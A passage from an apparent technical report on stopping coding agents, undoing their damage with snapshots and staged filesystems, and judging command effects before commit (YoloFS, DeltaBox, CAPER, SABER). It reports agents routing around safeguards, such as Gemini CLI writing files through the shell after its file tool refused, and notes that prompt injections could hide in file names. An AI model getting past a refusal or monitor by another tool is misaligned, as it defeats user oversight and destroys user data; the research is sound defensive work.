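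Each harness behaved the same way in all five runs, but Li and colleagues caution that five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. Even an occasional failure of this kind would be serious in a stop command, because the user believes the danger is over and stops watching. The results are for Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0, and an update could fix the problem or introduce it elsewhere.

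*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a similar case in the researchers' own harness. When they pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command in non-interactive mode, the harness immediately returned "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and had its full effect. After about 30 seconds the harness exited with code 0, which normally means success. This happened in all three runs.

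A stop also has to cover work that hasn't started yet. The same study requires that after a stop no new tool runs, no new request goes to the model, every open approval prompt disappears and all sub-agents halt. Otherwise a user might stop an agent and then approve a deletion from a prompt still on the screen. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends testing for such gaps by pressing stop at every phase of the agent's work: before a request to the model, while the answer arrives, during a tool call, while an approval prompt is open and during the wait before a retry. Some failures depend on exact timing, so it recommends repeating the approval test thirty times. Each test should check for live child processes as well as the message on the screen.

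### What a stop can break

The EU's AI Act requires a system to "come to a halt in a safe state". *The Law of Stop* notes that whether an agent has reached such a state depends on what its operator stopped and what survived each step. On a developer's machine, the main dangers are partial writes, interrupted migrations and locks.

Killing a program erases any data still in its own memory, but not data it has already passed to the kernel, so a file it was writing may end in the middle of a line. Programs that write to a temporary file and then rename it avoid this problem, because other programs find either the complete old version or the complete new one. Killing a package installation can leave a mixture of versions, since the installation changes thousands of files.

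The effect of stopping a database migration partway depends on the database. PostgreSQL can run most schema changes inside a transaction, and if the whole migration is in one transaction, stopping it halfway undoes all of its changes. MySQL commits most schema changes one by one. If a tripwire kills a ten-change migration after the sixth change, those six remain, and the application may not work with the partly changed schema. The database server may also keep running the current statement after the program on the user's machine is killed, in which case someone has to cancel the statement on the server as well.

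Killing a process and freezing it cause different problems with locks. When a process dies, the kernel releases the locks it manages for that process, but lock files that some programs create stay on disk. Git, for example, may leave `.git/index.lock` behind, and many later Git commands fail until someone deletes it. A frozen process keeps all its locks, so if it has a database transaction open, other users may have to wait for as long as the freeze lasts.

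Li and colleagues argue that agents need a stop signal with a grace period. On Unix, a program that handles SIGTERM can close its files and remove its lock files before it exits, while SIGKILL ends it at once. But a program can also ignore SIGTERM, and if `rm` somehow did so for a five-second grace period, it could delete another 50,000 files. The tripwire can make the grace period safe by blocking all deletions and overwrites of the user's files before it unfreezes the group and sends the signal. It should still let programs delete files they created themselves, which will usually include their lock files.

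A pause is better than a kill when the alarm may be false and the command would be hard to repeat, as with a long data conversion. It is a poor choice for a process that holds locks other people need. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause as a suspension that lasts until some condition is true or an optional time limit runs out, after which the agent resumes. Resuming automatically at the time limit is dangerous for a tripwire, because a paused wipe would continue if nobody answered the alarm. When the time runs out, the tripwire should keep the process frozen, or kill it if anyone else is waiting for its locks.

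If the agent has started a legitimate migration and then does something suspicious in another process, the tripwire can often let the migration finish and stop everything else. The harness has to start migrations in a separate subgroup so that the tripwire can tell them apart from the agent's other processes.

### What to tell the agent afterwards

If the harness survives the stop, it will return some result for the model's last command. Without an explanation, that result might be only exit code 137, which means SIGKILL ended the process. Linux also kills processes this way when memory runs out, so the model may reasonably treat the job as too large and retry it in smaller batches, each of which might stay below the tripwire's threshold.

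Refusals have a similar problem, because the agent can try another tool. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, Gemini CLI's file tool was set to refuse any write outside the project folder. The model wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. In another test, Claude Code's monitor blocked a harmless action as "irreversible local destruction", with a message that the agent could try another tool. That advice is useful when the block is a mistake, but after a correct block it could lead the agent to do the damage with a different tool.

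A good message therefore describes the forbidden effect, since a ban on one command leaves the others open. It also has to be accurate about what has already happened. If the harness reports that it aborted a command which in fact finished, the model will plan its next steps around files that no longer exist. After a stopped cleanup, the harness could send this:

> The monitor stopped your command after it deleted 212 files in `/home/ana/Documents`. None of its processes are still running. Do not delete, move or overwrite anything in that folder by any method, and do not try to repair it. The user will decide what to restore. You can continue writing the summary in `/home/ana/work`.

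The ban on repairs matters because a helpful agent may recreate the missing files from memory, and the user could mistake these for the originals. The last sentence gives the agent other work so that it doesn't abandon the whole task because of one forbidden step. If every remaining step depends on the deleted files, the message should tell the agent to wait for the user. The monitor should also leave individual file names out of the message, since an attacker could hide an instruction to the model in one.

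In the ActPlane tests, agents complied far more often when a refusal came with a reason. The rules tested were mostly project rules, such as running tests before a commit, so giving a reason may help less when an agent is in the middle of a large cleanup. If the agent responds to a refusal by trying several other ways to get the same result, the tripwire should end the session.

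## Keeping an undo with snapshots and staged changes

Stopping an agent limits the damage but doesn't reverse it. In the home-directory example, the agent had already deleted 199 files when the tripwire blocked the next deletion. The user can recover them only with a snapshot from before the wipe, or if the agent's changes were staged separately from the real files.

These methods differ in which files they cover, how long they take, and whether a command that destroys the files can also destroy the saved copies.

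### Git and built-in checkpoints

Most developers already have Git, which can restore any committed version of a file. As Zhong and colleagues point out, it misses files outside the repository and files it is configured to ignore, which often include secrets and large data files. Git also keeps its history in the project's `.git` folder, where the agent can delete it. In the forum thread *Antigravity Delete My C*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports losing two months of work because the agent deleted the Git folders along with the projects. Pushing commits to a server protects them from local deletion, provided the agent doesn't have permission to rewrite the server's copy.

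Many harnesses keep their own checkpoints. Claude Code saves one before each user prompt and keeps file snapshots for the latest 100. According to Anthropic, these checkpoints cover only edits made with Claude Code's file-editing tools. They don't cover files that a shell command changes or deletes, so they couldn't undo an `rm -rf` of the home directory. They also usually miss edits by sub-agents.

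Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* describes a broader version for the company's Hermes Agent. Hermes saves files to a separate "shadow" Git repository before it edits a file or runs a command from a list that includes `rm`, `mv` and `sed -i`. Like a denylist, the list is incomplete. It doesn't include `rsync` or a Python script that deletes files. Hermes takes at most one checkpoint per folder per conversation turn, so it can't separate the effects of several commands in one turn. It skips files over 10 MB, folders with more than 50,000 files and the home directory. The shadow repository is inside the home directory by default, so wiping that directory would delete it too. Checkpoints are off by default.

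### Copies, snapshots and layers

The simplest alternative is to copy the whole folder before each risky command. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) tested this on a project of about 250 MB. Installing a Python package took 4.69 seconds without the copy and 6.51 seconds with it. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but these two times make it 39%. The delay grows with the size of the folder. At the same speed, copying a 100 GB home directory would take about 12 minutes per command.

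Yan's prototype restores the copy only if the command reports an error. It did so correctly in all 20 tests with failing commands. But `rm -rf` on the wrong folder normally succeeds, so the prototype deletes the copy. A tripwire has to keep the copy until someone has checked what the command did.

Btrfs and ZFS are copy-on-write filesystems, so a snapshot takes almost no space at first. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) puts the time to take a Btrfs snapshot at 10 to 100 milliseconds, compared with 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds for copying a folder. If a service with root access takes the snapshots and keeps them out of the agent's reach, an agent without root access can't delete them.

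However, the user's disk must already have one of these formats. Each snapshot covers only folders that someone selected in advance, and it includes changes from every program that writes to them. Rolling back a whole folder therefore also discards the user's recent work. Copying individual files out of the snapshot avoids this.

OverlayFS, which is part of Linux, puts a writable layer on top of a read-only base. When a program changes a file from the base, OverlayFS copies the file to the writable layer, and when a program deletes one, it leaves a marker there that hides the original. Discarding the writable layer undoes these changes. The agent can't damage the base if it has no other route to those files.

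A single layer combines the changes from all the agent's commands, though, so undoing just one command requires a new layer for each command. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots because the list of layers exceeded the kernel's length limit. Renaming a file from the base also copies its full contents, which is slow for a large file.

A virtual-machine snapshot saves the memory of an entire simulated computer, usually together with its disk. The host machine stores the snapshot, so an agent inside the virtual machine can't reach it. The snapshot doesn't cover folders shared with the host, which is often where the user's project is. Taking one is also slow, because the machine has to pause. Dong and colleagues give a range of 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds for Firecracker, a lightweight virtual-machine system, excluding the disk.

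### Transactions in operating systems

Databases have for decades offered a stronger kind of undo, the transaction, which is a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. *Operating System Transactions* (Porter, Hofmann and colleagues, 2009) proposed the same for system calls. A program marks the start and end of a series of calls, other programs can't see the intermediate states, and the kernel makes all the results visible at once. The prototype, TxOS, supported 150 system calls in a modified Linux kernel, according to the research group OSCAR Lab, but Linux never adopted it.

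Microsoft shipped transactions for files, called Transactional NTFS, with Windows Vista. It logged how to reverse each change so it could restore the old state if a transaction failed. But Microsoft's *Alternatives to using Transactional NTFS* reports "extremely limited developer interest" in the feature, mainly because of its complexity, and advises against using it because a future version of Windows may drop it.

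Programmers had to write their software to use Transactional NTFS, and for a single document they could get most of the benefit by writing a new file and replacing the old one with it. An agent's harness can wrap any command in a transaction without changing the program the command runs. Agents also need transactions more, because nobody knows beforehand what a command will do.

### How YoloFS stages changes

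YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built for agents, applies this idea to a whole session. It is a Linux kernel filesystem that sits on top of the existing one. The agent's commands run with YoloFS as their root folder, so they have no other path to the real files. YoloFS keeps track of changes with three structures:

- **The file store** is a folder of numbered files with the contents of everything the agent has created or changed.
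- **The override tree** is a map in memory. It links each changed path to a numbered file, to a location among the real files, or to nothing if the agent deleted it.
- **The journal** is a log on disk of every change to the override tree.

Zhong and colleagues demonstrate the design with six system calls on a folder `a/` that contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`.

1. `open(a/x, O_TRUNC)` opens `x` and empties it. YoloFS creates an empty file, number 1, in the store and links `a/x` to it.
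2. `write()` puts new text into file 1. The journal gets no entry, because no path has changed.
3. `unlink(a/y)` deletes `y`. YoloFS marks `a/y` as absent but leaves the real file on the disk.
4. `rename(a/x, a/y)` gives the new file the name of the deleted one. YoloFS links `a/y` to file 1 and marks `a/x` as absent.
5. `mkdir(c/)` creates a folder, which YoloFS stores as number 2.
6. `rename(a/, c/b/)` moves the original folder into the new one. YoloFS links `c/b/` to the real folder `a/` and marks `a/` as absent, without copying anything.

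The agent now finds two files in `c/b/`: `z`, which is unchanged, and `y`, which contains the text from step 2. On the real disk, `a/` still holds the original `x`, `y` and `z`.

At the end of the session, a separate program replays the journal and shows the user that, overall, `a/` moved to `c/b/`, `x` disappeared and `y` changed. If the user commits, the program applies the final state of each path to the real files. If the user aborts, YoloFS clears the override tree, the file store and the journal. The kernel rejects commits from the agent's side, and the agent can't abort the session either.

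YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command by adding a marker to the journal and raising a counter called the generation. If the agent later opens a staged file from an earlier generation for writing, YoloFS creates a new numbered file and keeps the old one. To return to a snapshot, YoloFS replays the journal entries that led to its marker and installs the resulting tree. Normal file operations use only the current tree, so they don't slow down as snapshots accumulate.

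Going back to an earlier state in YoloFS deletes nothing. The filesystem records the jump as another marker, and the agent can return to the state it left if the jump was a mistake. A user investigating an incident can still examine the evidence of what the agent did. By contrast, rolling back a ZFS filesystem discards everything after the chosen snapshot, including that evidence.

Undo can't reverse an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS also has access rules for reading. If the rule for a path is `ask`, the kernel holds the operation until the user answers, and refuses it if no answer comes in time. The user can turn the answer into a lasting rule for that path.

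### Tests of YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues repeated their test with 11 small projects in which a routine command does hidden damage. This time Claude Code ran its commands through YoloFS and received a list of created, changed and deleted files after each one. They didn't tell it to look for damage. No real files changed in any project, and in eight of them the agent noticed the problem and went back to the previous snapshot by itself. In one case, a compiled code checker had deleted two files. The agent had no source code to read, but it reasoned that deleting files was unusual for such a tool.

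In the other three projects, the agent accepted the damage because it seemed to fit the task. One deployment script copied the `src/` folder to a new location and deleted the original, which the agent considered normal. An installation script overwrote the `.env` file with default values, and the agent judged the new contents safe. Both changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. But the test didn't involve real users, and people who approve nearly every permission prompt may approve a list of file changes just as readily. The agent's eight successes may also be hard to repeat in a large build, where two deleted files could be in a list of thousands.

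A second test checked whether YoloFS interferes with ordinary work. Each of its 112 tasks was a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file, inside the project, outside it or through a symbolic link. Claude Code completed 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. It averaged 0.4 permission prompts per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without. Codex completed every task and also averaged 0.4 prompts, so YoloFS did not reduce prompts compared with Codex. The prompt counts exclude the review before a commit.

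YoloFS read and wrote a 1 GB staged file at speeds within 2% of ext4, the ordinary Linux filesystem underneath it. In a longer test that built and edited the Linux kernel, it was about as fast as ext4, apart from taking 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS. When an agent first opens a real file for writing, YoloFS copies the whole file, so a small change to a 50 GB disk image would take a long time. The 1 GB test doesn't include this delay because its file was already staged.

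YoloFS needs its own kernel module, which many users can't install. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) introduced BranchFS, a FUSE filesystem that works without root access. It gives each attempt at a task its own branch, which holds only the changed files. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Committing took 0.3 milliseconds for 1 KB of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for 1 MB, and discarding 1 MB took 0.9 milliseconds.

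Those times are excellent, but ordinary file access can be much slower. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison, BranchFS added more than two minutes to a 20-second kernel build, then hit a bug and couldn't continue. It also has a safety gap. If a symbolic link in the branch gives the full path of a file outside it, writes through the link go to the real file and aren't staged. Wang and Zheng designed BranchFS for software that tries several solutions and keeps the first that works, so a script can commit a branch as soon as its tests pass. A tripwire would have to deny the agent access to the commit command.

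### Restoring memory together with files

YoloFS and BranchFS restore files but not the memory of running programs. That is enough if every program the agent started has finished. But suppose a web server is still running and has loaded a settings file that the agent damaged. If the tripwire restores only the file, the server keeps using the damaged settings and may write them back to disk the next time it saves. Restoring only the memory leaves the program relying on files that have since changed. With a running database, such a mismatch can corrupt the data.

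For most tripwires, the simplest solution is to kill the agent's programs, restore the files and restart the programs. This loses whatever the programs had in memory, such as the results of a long calculation. DeltaBox avoids that loss by saving memory and files together. Dong and colleagues built it for agents that explore many solutions and often return to an earlier point. They found that an average step changed 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the file data, so DeltaBox saves only the changes.

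It takes a checkpoint when the agent has finished an action and is waiting for the model's next response:

1. The agent's process copies itself with the system call `fork`. The two processes share their memory until one of them changes something, and DeltaBox freezes the new one as a template.
2. DeltaFS, a modified OverlayFS, makes the current layer of file changes read-only and puts an empty layer on top.
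3. In the background, a Linux tool called CRIU writes the process's state to disk, in case DeltaBox later has to remove the template to free memory.

To restore, DeltaBox kills the current process, switches the files back to the saved layers and forks the template. The new process continues from just after the checkpoint, with matching memory and files.

A checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds but adds no delay, because it runs while the agent waits for the model. A restore takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. Dong and colleagues also ran E2B, a sandbox system that snapshots whole virtual machines, on their own server. E2B took 1,072 milliseconds to checkpoint and 425 milliseconds to restore.

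The difference in restore time hardly matters for a tripwire, because a half-second wait after a wipe is acceptable. Checkpoint time matters more because the delay comes after every command. E2B's checkpoints would add about three and a half minutes to a 200-command session, while DeltaBox's would add almost nothing.

DeltaBox covers the task's repository and the agent's own processes, but not files elsewhere in the virtual machine, so it couldn't undo the deletion of a home directory. Without a limit on templates, memory use also grew 4.7 times within 28 checkpoints.

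If a tripwire rewinds the model's conversation along with the environment, the model loses its record of what went wrong and may well issue the same destructive command again. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both together but keeps a memory of the failed attempt. A tripwire can get much the same result by adding a message about the incident to the restored conversation. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ACRFence* that a restored agent may repeat a payment that the restore didn't undo, so the message should also list any external actions.

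### The methods compared

The times for Git, copies, Btrfs and virtual machines in this table are the typical ranges that Dong and colleagues give.

| Method | What it covers | Time to save | Time to restore | Can the agent destroy the history? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git | Committed files in one repository | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s | Yes, by deleting `.git` |
| Full copy | One folder | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s | Yes, if it can write to the copy |
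| Btrfs or ZFS snapshot | Folders selected in advance | 10–100 ms (Btrfs) | 10 ms–1 s (Btrfs) | Not without root, if stored out of reach |
| OverlayFS | Everything inside the mount | A remount for each snapshot | A remount | Not the base, if it has no other path there |
| Virtual-machine snapshot | Memory, and the disk if included | 0.2–2 s | 0.1–0.7 s | No, the host stores it |
| YoloFS | All files the agent can reach | One journal entry | A replay of the journal | No |
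| BranchFS | One folder | 0.3 ms | 0.3–0.9 ms | Yes, unless commits are out of its reach |
| DeltaBox | One repository and the agent's processes | 11 ms, hidden | 2 ms | Not from inside its own branch |

"No" applies only if the agent hasn't gained root access or escaped from its sandbox. Even then, most of these methods keep the saved state on the same disk as the originals, so the user still needs a backup on another machine in case the disk fails.

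YoloFS is the best match for a tripwire because it covers files outside the project and doesn't let the agent decide whether to commit changes. If you can't install it, Btrfs or ZFS snapshots are a good substitute on a machine that already uses one of those filesystems. Git is useful in either case, but it shouldn't be the only undo for an agent that can write to `.git`.

### How often to save

If a system takes a snapshot every T minutes and damage can occur at any moment, a restore loses T/2 minutes of work on average and T minutes at worst. With hourly snapshots, an agent that edits four files a minute would lose an average of half an hour of work, or 120 edits.

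More frequent snapshots lose less work but take more time. Suppose each snapshot pauses work for *c* seconds, and damage occurs λ times per second of work. With T now in seconds, the time lost per second of work is

c/T + λT/2

The first term is the time spent taking snapshots and the second is the time spent redoing lost work. The total is lowest when T = √(2c/λ). If an agent does damage once in 100 hours, λ is 1/360,000 per second. A snapshot that takes one second, roughly as long as E2B's, is then worth taking every 14 minutes. One that takes 10 milliseconds is worth taking every 85 seconds.

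The rate of damage is a guess, and the formula treats a second of lost work as no worse than a second of waiting. That may be fair for code the agent can write again, but the interval should be much shorter for text that a person wrote by hand.

Taking a snapshot before every command is usually better than taking one on a schedule. Suppose an agent receives a prompt at 14:00, runs 120 commands and deletes its source folder with the last one at 14:40. Restoring an hourly snapshot from 14:00 loses 40 minutes of work, as does restoring a snapshot taken only once per prompt. With a snapshot before each command, the restore loses only what changed after the last command started. The 120 snapshots take 1.2 seconds in total at 10 milliseconds each, or just over two minutes at E2B's speed.

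Per-command snapshots help less when one command runs for hours, because the only snapshot dates from its start. Taking more snapshots on a timer while the command runs can help. Per-command snapshots also help less when nobody notices the damage straight away. If command 40 empties a file and the user discovers this after command 120, returning to the state before command 40 also undoes the work of the 80 later commands. Copying only that file from the old snapshot is better.

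This works only if the old snapshot still exists. Hermes keeps 20 checkpoints per project by default. By command 120, a system that kept only the last 20 per-command snapshots would have long since deleted the one taken before command 40. A system can limit storage by keeping every snapshot from the current session but only a few from each earlier one.

### When the undo destroys work

An undo changes and deletes many files at once, so a mistake in it can do as much harm as the agent. In *Bug Report*, a thread on Google's developer forum, an Antigravity user describes clicking "Restore" on an earlier message. The confirmation window offered to delete files that the agent had touched in later turns. When the user confirmed, Antigravity deleted those files instead of restoring their earlier contents. Another user reported the same problem twice in one day and recovered the files from Git. Google's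 staff later replied that the issue "should now be resolved".

Users of the coding tool Cursor have reported similar losses. In *Critical Data Loss Bug*, a user undid a change to one file, and Cursor deleted many others that the agent had handled earlier, including some that Git wasn't tracking. Cursor's staff replied that they were already tracking the problem and recommended frequent commits until they had a fix. In an earlier thread, *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent*, a user with several agents open undid one agent's changes, and Cursor reverted the other agents' changes too.

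Some undo features delete files by design. A member of Cursor's staff explains in *Reverting Changes is Complelty Broken* (2026) that an undo deletes any file the agent created during the session, because the file's original state is "not existing". That is logical, but the user may have spent an hour writing in the file since then. GitHub warns that rewinding in Copilot's command-line tool reverts manual edits as well as the agent's, and deletes any new files in the workspace, whoever made them.

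An undo can also fail silently. In *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, the forum user _Z11 describes a script that emptied about 54 files by opening each one for writing before reading it. Clicking "Undo" had no visible effect and gave no error message. The user restored the project from Git and lost all uncommitted work. Google's staff couldn't reproduce the problem.

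Hermes has two good protections against such losses. It takes a snapshot before each rollback, so the user can undo the rollback. It also records a hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) each time the agent writes a file with its file tools. If the file no longer matches that hash at rollback, Hermes treats it as edited by the user and leaves it unchanged.

But a file that the agent has overwritten with a shell command doesn't match its hash either. According to Nous Research, the default rollback skips every mismatched file, so it would leave this one unrestored, as if the user had edited it. To undo the damage, the user would have to choose the full restore, which also overwrites manual edits.

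A tripwire with kernel sensors can avoid this mistake because it knows which process last wrote to each file. Once every program that might write to the files has stopped, it can save the current state and then decide file by file:

- If the agent made the last change, the tripwire restores the old version.
- If the user edited the file after the agent did, the tripwire keeps the user's version and puts the old one next to it under another name.
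- If the agent created the file, the tripwire moves it to a holding folder instead of deleting it.

It should show the user this list before it changes anything, and afterwards check that each restored file matches the saved copy.

Staged changes carry the same risk at the commit. Suppose the agent stages a new version of `report.md` at 10:00, the user edits the real `report.md` at 10:30, and the user accepts the agent's changes at 11:00. If the commit simply replaces the real file with the staged one, the user's edit is lost. *User-level operating system transactions* (Spinellis, 2009) describes a tool that let ordinary users commit or abort a group of file operations. To address this problem, it checked for conflicts when the user was ready to commit, rather than locking files. For an agent, the check would compare the real file with the version the agent started from. If they differ, the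 user has to merge the real file with the staged one or choose between them.

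## Running a command first and committing it after inspection

In YoloFS, the user reviews the whole session at the end and decides whether to commit the staged changes. Another approach is to decide after each command, by running it in isolation and inspecting its effects before committing or discarding them.

This makes a slow judge safe to use. In the earlier example, a command deleted 32,000 files in the 3.2 seconds a language model took to decide. If the command had run on staged files, the judge could have taken a minute and the user would only have had to wait.

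### From snapshot to commit

*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes `try`, a Linux tool that lets a user inspect a single command's file changes before committing them. The user types `try` in front of the command, which then runs on an OverlayFS layer without needing root access. `try` lists the files the command created, changed or deleted, and the user can apply all of the changes, some of them or none.

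One of the paper's examples is a cleanup script, written by a language model, that works out which folder it is in and deletes everything there. When called from some locations, the script fails to find its folder, and `rm` then deletes everything the user has permission to delete. With `try`, the user sees a list that starts with `/home (deleted)` and `/etc (deleted)`, while the real folders are still intact.

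Some programs have a dry-run option, which prints what they would do. Lamprou and colleagues compared `try` with five of these options. `try` took 0.26 seconds on average, compared with 0.03 for the built-in options, because it actually runs the command and then discards the result. In one case, it also reported effects that the dry-run mode of `rsync` left out of its log file. Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` for accidents and don't claim that it can contain a program that is trying to escape. `try` also leaves the network on unless the user turns it off.

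CAPER, the system presented in *Shall We Approve?*, gives the decision to a language model. Each task has its own Docker container with the network switched off, and every shell command goes through five steps:

1. **Snapshot.** CAPER saves the state of the container's files.
2. **Run.** The command runs once in the container under `strace`, a tool that records system calls. CAPER holds back the command's output.
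3. **Summarise.** CAPER condenses the recording into a short effects report.
4. **Judge.** A language model separate from the agent reads the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report. It answers "allow" or "block" and gives a reason.
5. **Commit or discard.** If the judge allows the command, the container keeps its new state and the agent gets the output. If not, CAPER deletes the container, starts a new one from the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

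CAPER holds back the output because a rollback can't remove a password from the agent's conversation, which usually goes to a model provider's servers.

### The effects report

A raw recording is too long to be useful to a judge. In CAPER's tests, the median recording for one command was 62.5 KB, most of it routine activity such as loading libraries. The median report was 0.9 KB, and CAPER caps reports at 8 KB. It keeps four kinds of event:

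- **Lasting file changes.** CAPER finds these by comparing the workspace before and after the command. For small text files, it includes the lines that the command removed and added.
- **Connection attempts.** The report gives the destination and the process responsible.
- **Output.** The report lists the files that the same process had read before it wrote the output.
- **Reads of credentials.** These appear even if the command then did nothing visible with them. If the output seems to contain a secret, the report gives the type of secret but not its value.

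The report also records how many events CAPER left out and whether the command finished, because the judge might otherwise take missing evidence as a sign of safety.

In one test, the agent ran `check-deps.py`, a project script that supposedly checks dependencies. According to the report, the script read `.env`, changed no files and tried to reach three outside addresses, but failed because the network was off. Nothing in the request or the command indicated that the script would do this. The judge blocked the command because a dependency check doesn't need the project's credentials.

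### SABER and the safe twins

The researchers tested CAPER on two benchmarks. One of them, *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), has 716 tasks in which an agent works on a project and can cause a specific harm. In some tasks, a project file contains malicious instructions. In others, the agent may choose a dangerous shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small migration would do. In the rest, a reasonable request is dangerous in its context, for example because the database is the one that customers use. Fixed rules check each run for harm, and a language model can add violations that the rules missed. Claude Opus 4.6, the safest of the 13 models that *SABER* tested, did harm in 54.7% of its runs, excluding those where it failed or refused needlessly. CAPER's tests used the 682 tasks that need only a shell.

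CAPER's developers built the other benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, from Zhong and colleagues' small projects with hidden damage. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool for a routine job. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user didn't mention. Each task has a safe twin with the same request, command and files but harmless tool code, so blocking the twin's command is always a mistake.

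The figures in this table are percentages of tasks. All runs use GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent model, except those of the bottom two rows' rivals.

 

| System | Harm on SABER | Safely completed on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safely completed on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7 | 57.4 | 71.6 | 17.6 | – |
| CARE, a rule-based checker | 15.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 15.7 | 2.0 |
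| YoloFS | 21.2 | 54.1 | 35.3 | 22.5 | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8 | 44.0 | 62.7 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0 | 45.5 | 6.9 | 40.2 | 2.0 |
| CAPER | 6.7 | 48.6 | 7.8 | 60.8 | 1.0 |

Three models trained to flag unsafe requests or actions did no better than auto mode on either benchmark. CAPER's 6.7% on SABER therefore compares with at least 14.8% for the six existing systems, and its 7.8% on YoloFS-Ext compares with at least 35.3%.

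CAPER blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only one of the 102 twins. Without the effects report, the same judge blocked 61.8% of the twins. It had no good way to tell a dangerous tool from a harmless one, so it often blocked both.

A block often led the agent to a safer method. In one task, a compiled deployment tool replaced the source file `app.js` with a comment. The judge blocked the command, and the agent deployed the project by copying the files itself. In another task, `make migrate` also dropped three tables, and the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. After the block, the agent backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

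CAPER's overall lead on SABER does not clearly extend to the harm that a destruction tripwire is meant to prevent. In tasks about destroying data, harm occurred in 14.3% of runs with CAPER and 13.0% with auto mode. In tasks about destroying files, the rates were 10.6% with CAPER and 8.5% with CARE. These differences are too small to rank the systems, but they suggest that CAPER's lead comes mostly from other harms, such as leaks and tampering with code. A text-based judge may already be able to recognize an openly destructive command from its text.

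CAPER also reduced the share of SABER tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% to 48.6%, while safe refusals rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. It blocked at least one command in 78.8% of the tasks. SABER has no matched safe versions of its tasks, so the number of unnecessary blocks is unknown. The 1.0% false-positive rate comes from tiny projects whose safe and harmful versions differ by only one clearly harmful operation, and real work will probably produce more mistakes.

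The researchers corrected SABER's scoring rules after finding false alarms. For example, the rules counted a search for the text `scp` as running the program `scp`. Changing a benchmark's scoring is a reason for caution, but CAPER also had the lowest harm rate under the original rules, at 9.0% compared with at least 16.0% for the others.

### Predicted and observed effects

If a model could predict a command's effects, the judge could decide whether to allow it without the command being run. In a test of this, GPT-5.6 Luna, which also served as CAPER's judge, read each command and the files it referred to and predicted what would happen. Harm on YoloFS-Ext was 3.9% (four tasks) when the judge used these predictions and 7.8% (eight tasks) when it used observed effects, a difference that could easily be chance. But with predictions, the judge blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. These included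 every twin with a compiled tool, because the model couldn't read the program.

Prediction therefore protects files about as well but stops far too much legitimate work. It could still be useful for commands that a sandbox can't run.

When the report left out the lines that a command removed and added, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%, and all of the increase came from overwritten files. A list of changed files makes a deletion obvious but may show an overwrite only as a change in size.

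The judge did best when it saw only the command and the report, with 1.0% harm and no blocked twins. The conversation may have made some of the damage look like part of the task. Leaving out the request would still be risky in general, because whether it is right to delete a folder can depend on the task.

### Time and money

The judge took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, about the same as without the report. The sandbox added about 0.5 seconds for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. A SABER task needed about ten approvals, so the total wait was roughly 40 seconds. Model use cost 1.9 cents per task. The judge accounted for 1.4 cents of that, more than twice as much as the agent, which ran on a cheap model. CAPER compares the workspace before and after each command, so the delay would probably be longer in a large project.

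Speculative execution could shorten the wait. *AOSpec* (2026) describes a system that runs tool calls before the model has requested them and lets the model continue from a predicted result while a slow tool is still running. It relies on sandboxes such as DeltaBox to undo wrong guesses, and it excludes calls whose effects a sandbox can't isolate. A tripwire could let the agent continue from an uncommitted result while the judge decides, then roll back both the agent and the command's effects if the judge blocks the command. But the agent would receive the output before the judge had approved it, so this suits only commands that haven't read any secrets.

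### Who should judge the effects

In Zhong and colleagues' design, the agent judges the effects first and the user makes the final decision. This interrupts the user less often, and the agent can investigate a strange change because it knows the task. CAPER's developers argue that something outside the agent should make the decision before the commit, because the agent has already decided that the command was a good idea.

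The results support the first part of that argument. With YoloFS, the agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. The agent could usually repair the damage once it recognised a problem, but it often didn't recognise one.

The comparison provides little evidence about the user's final review, because it left that step out. The researchers counted a task as harmful if the damage was in the staged files that the user would receive, even though the real files would still be intact. They also rebuilt only the parts of YoloFS that the agent uses, without the access rules that can prompt the user before a program reads a secret. On SABER, the harm rate was 21.2% with YoloFS and 19.7% with no approval. The researchers attribute YoloFS's result to leaked credentials that can't be recalled.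 The missing access rules might have prevented some of the leaks, and the difference is within the margin of error.

The result also depends on the models. Each system ran each task once, with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, and a stronger agent might notice more of its own mistakes. CAPER's judge was a different model, so CAPER's advantage may come from the judge's ability as much as its independence. When a weaker judge was given the same reports, harm was 33.3%, almost as high as with YoloFS. A fairer test would use the same model as agent and judge.

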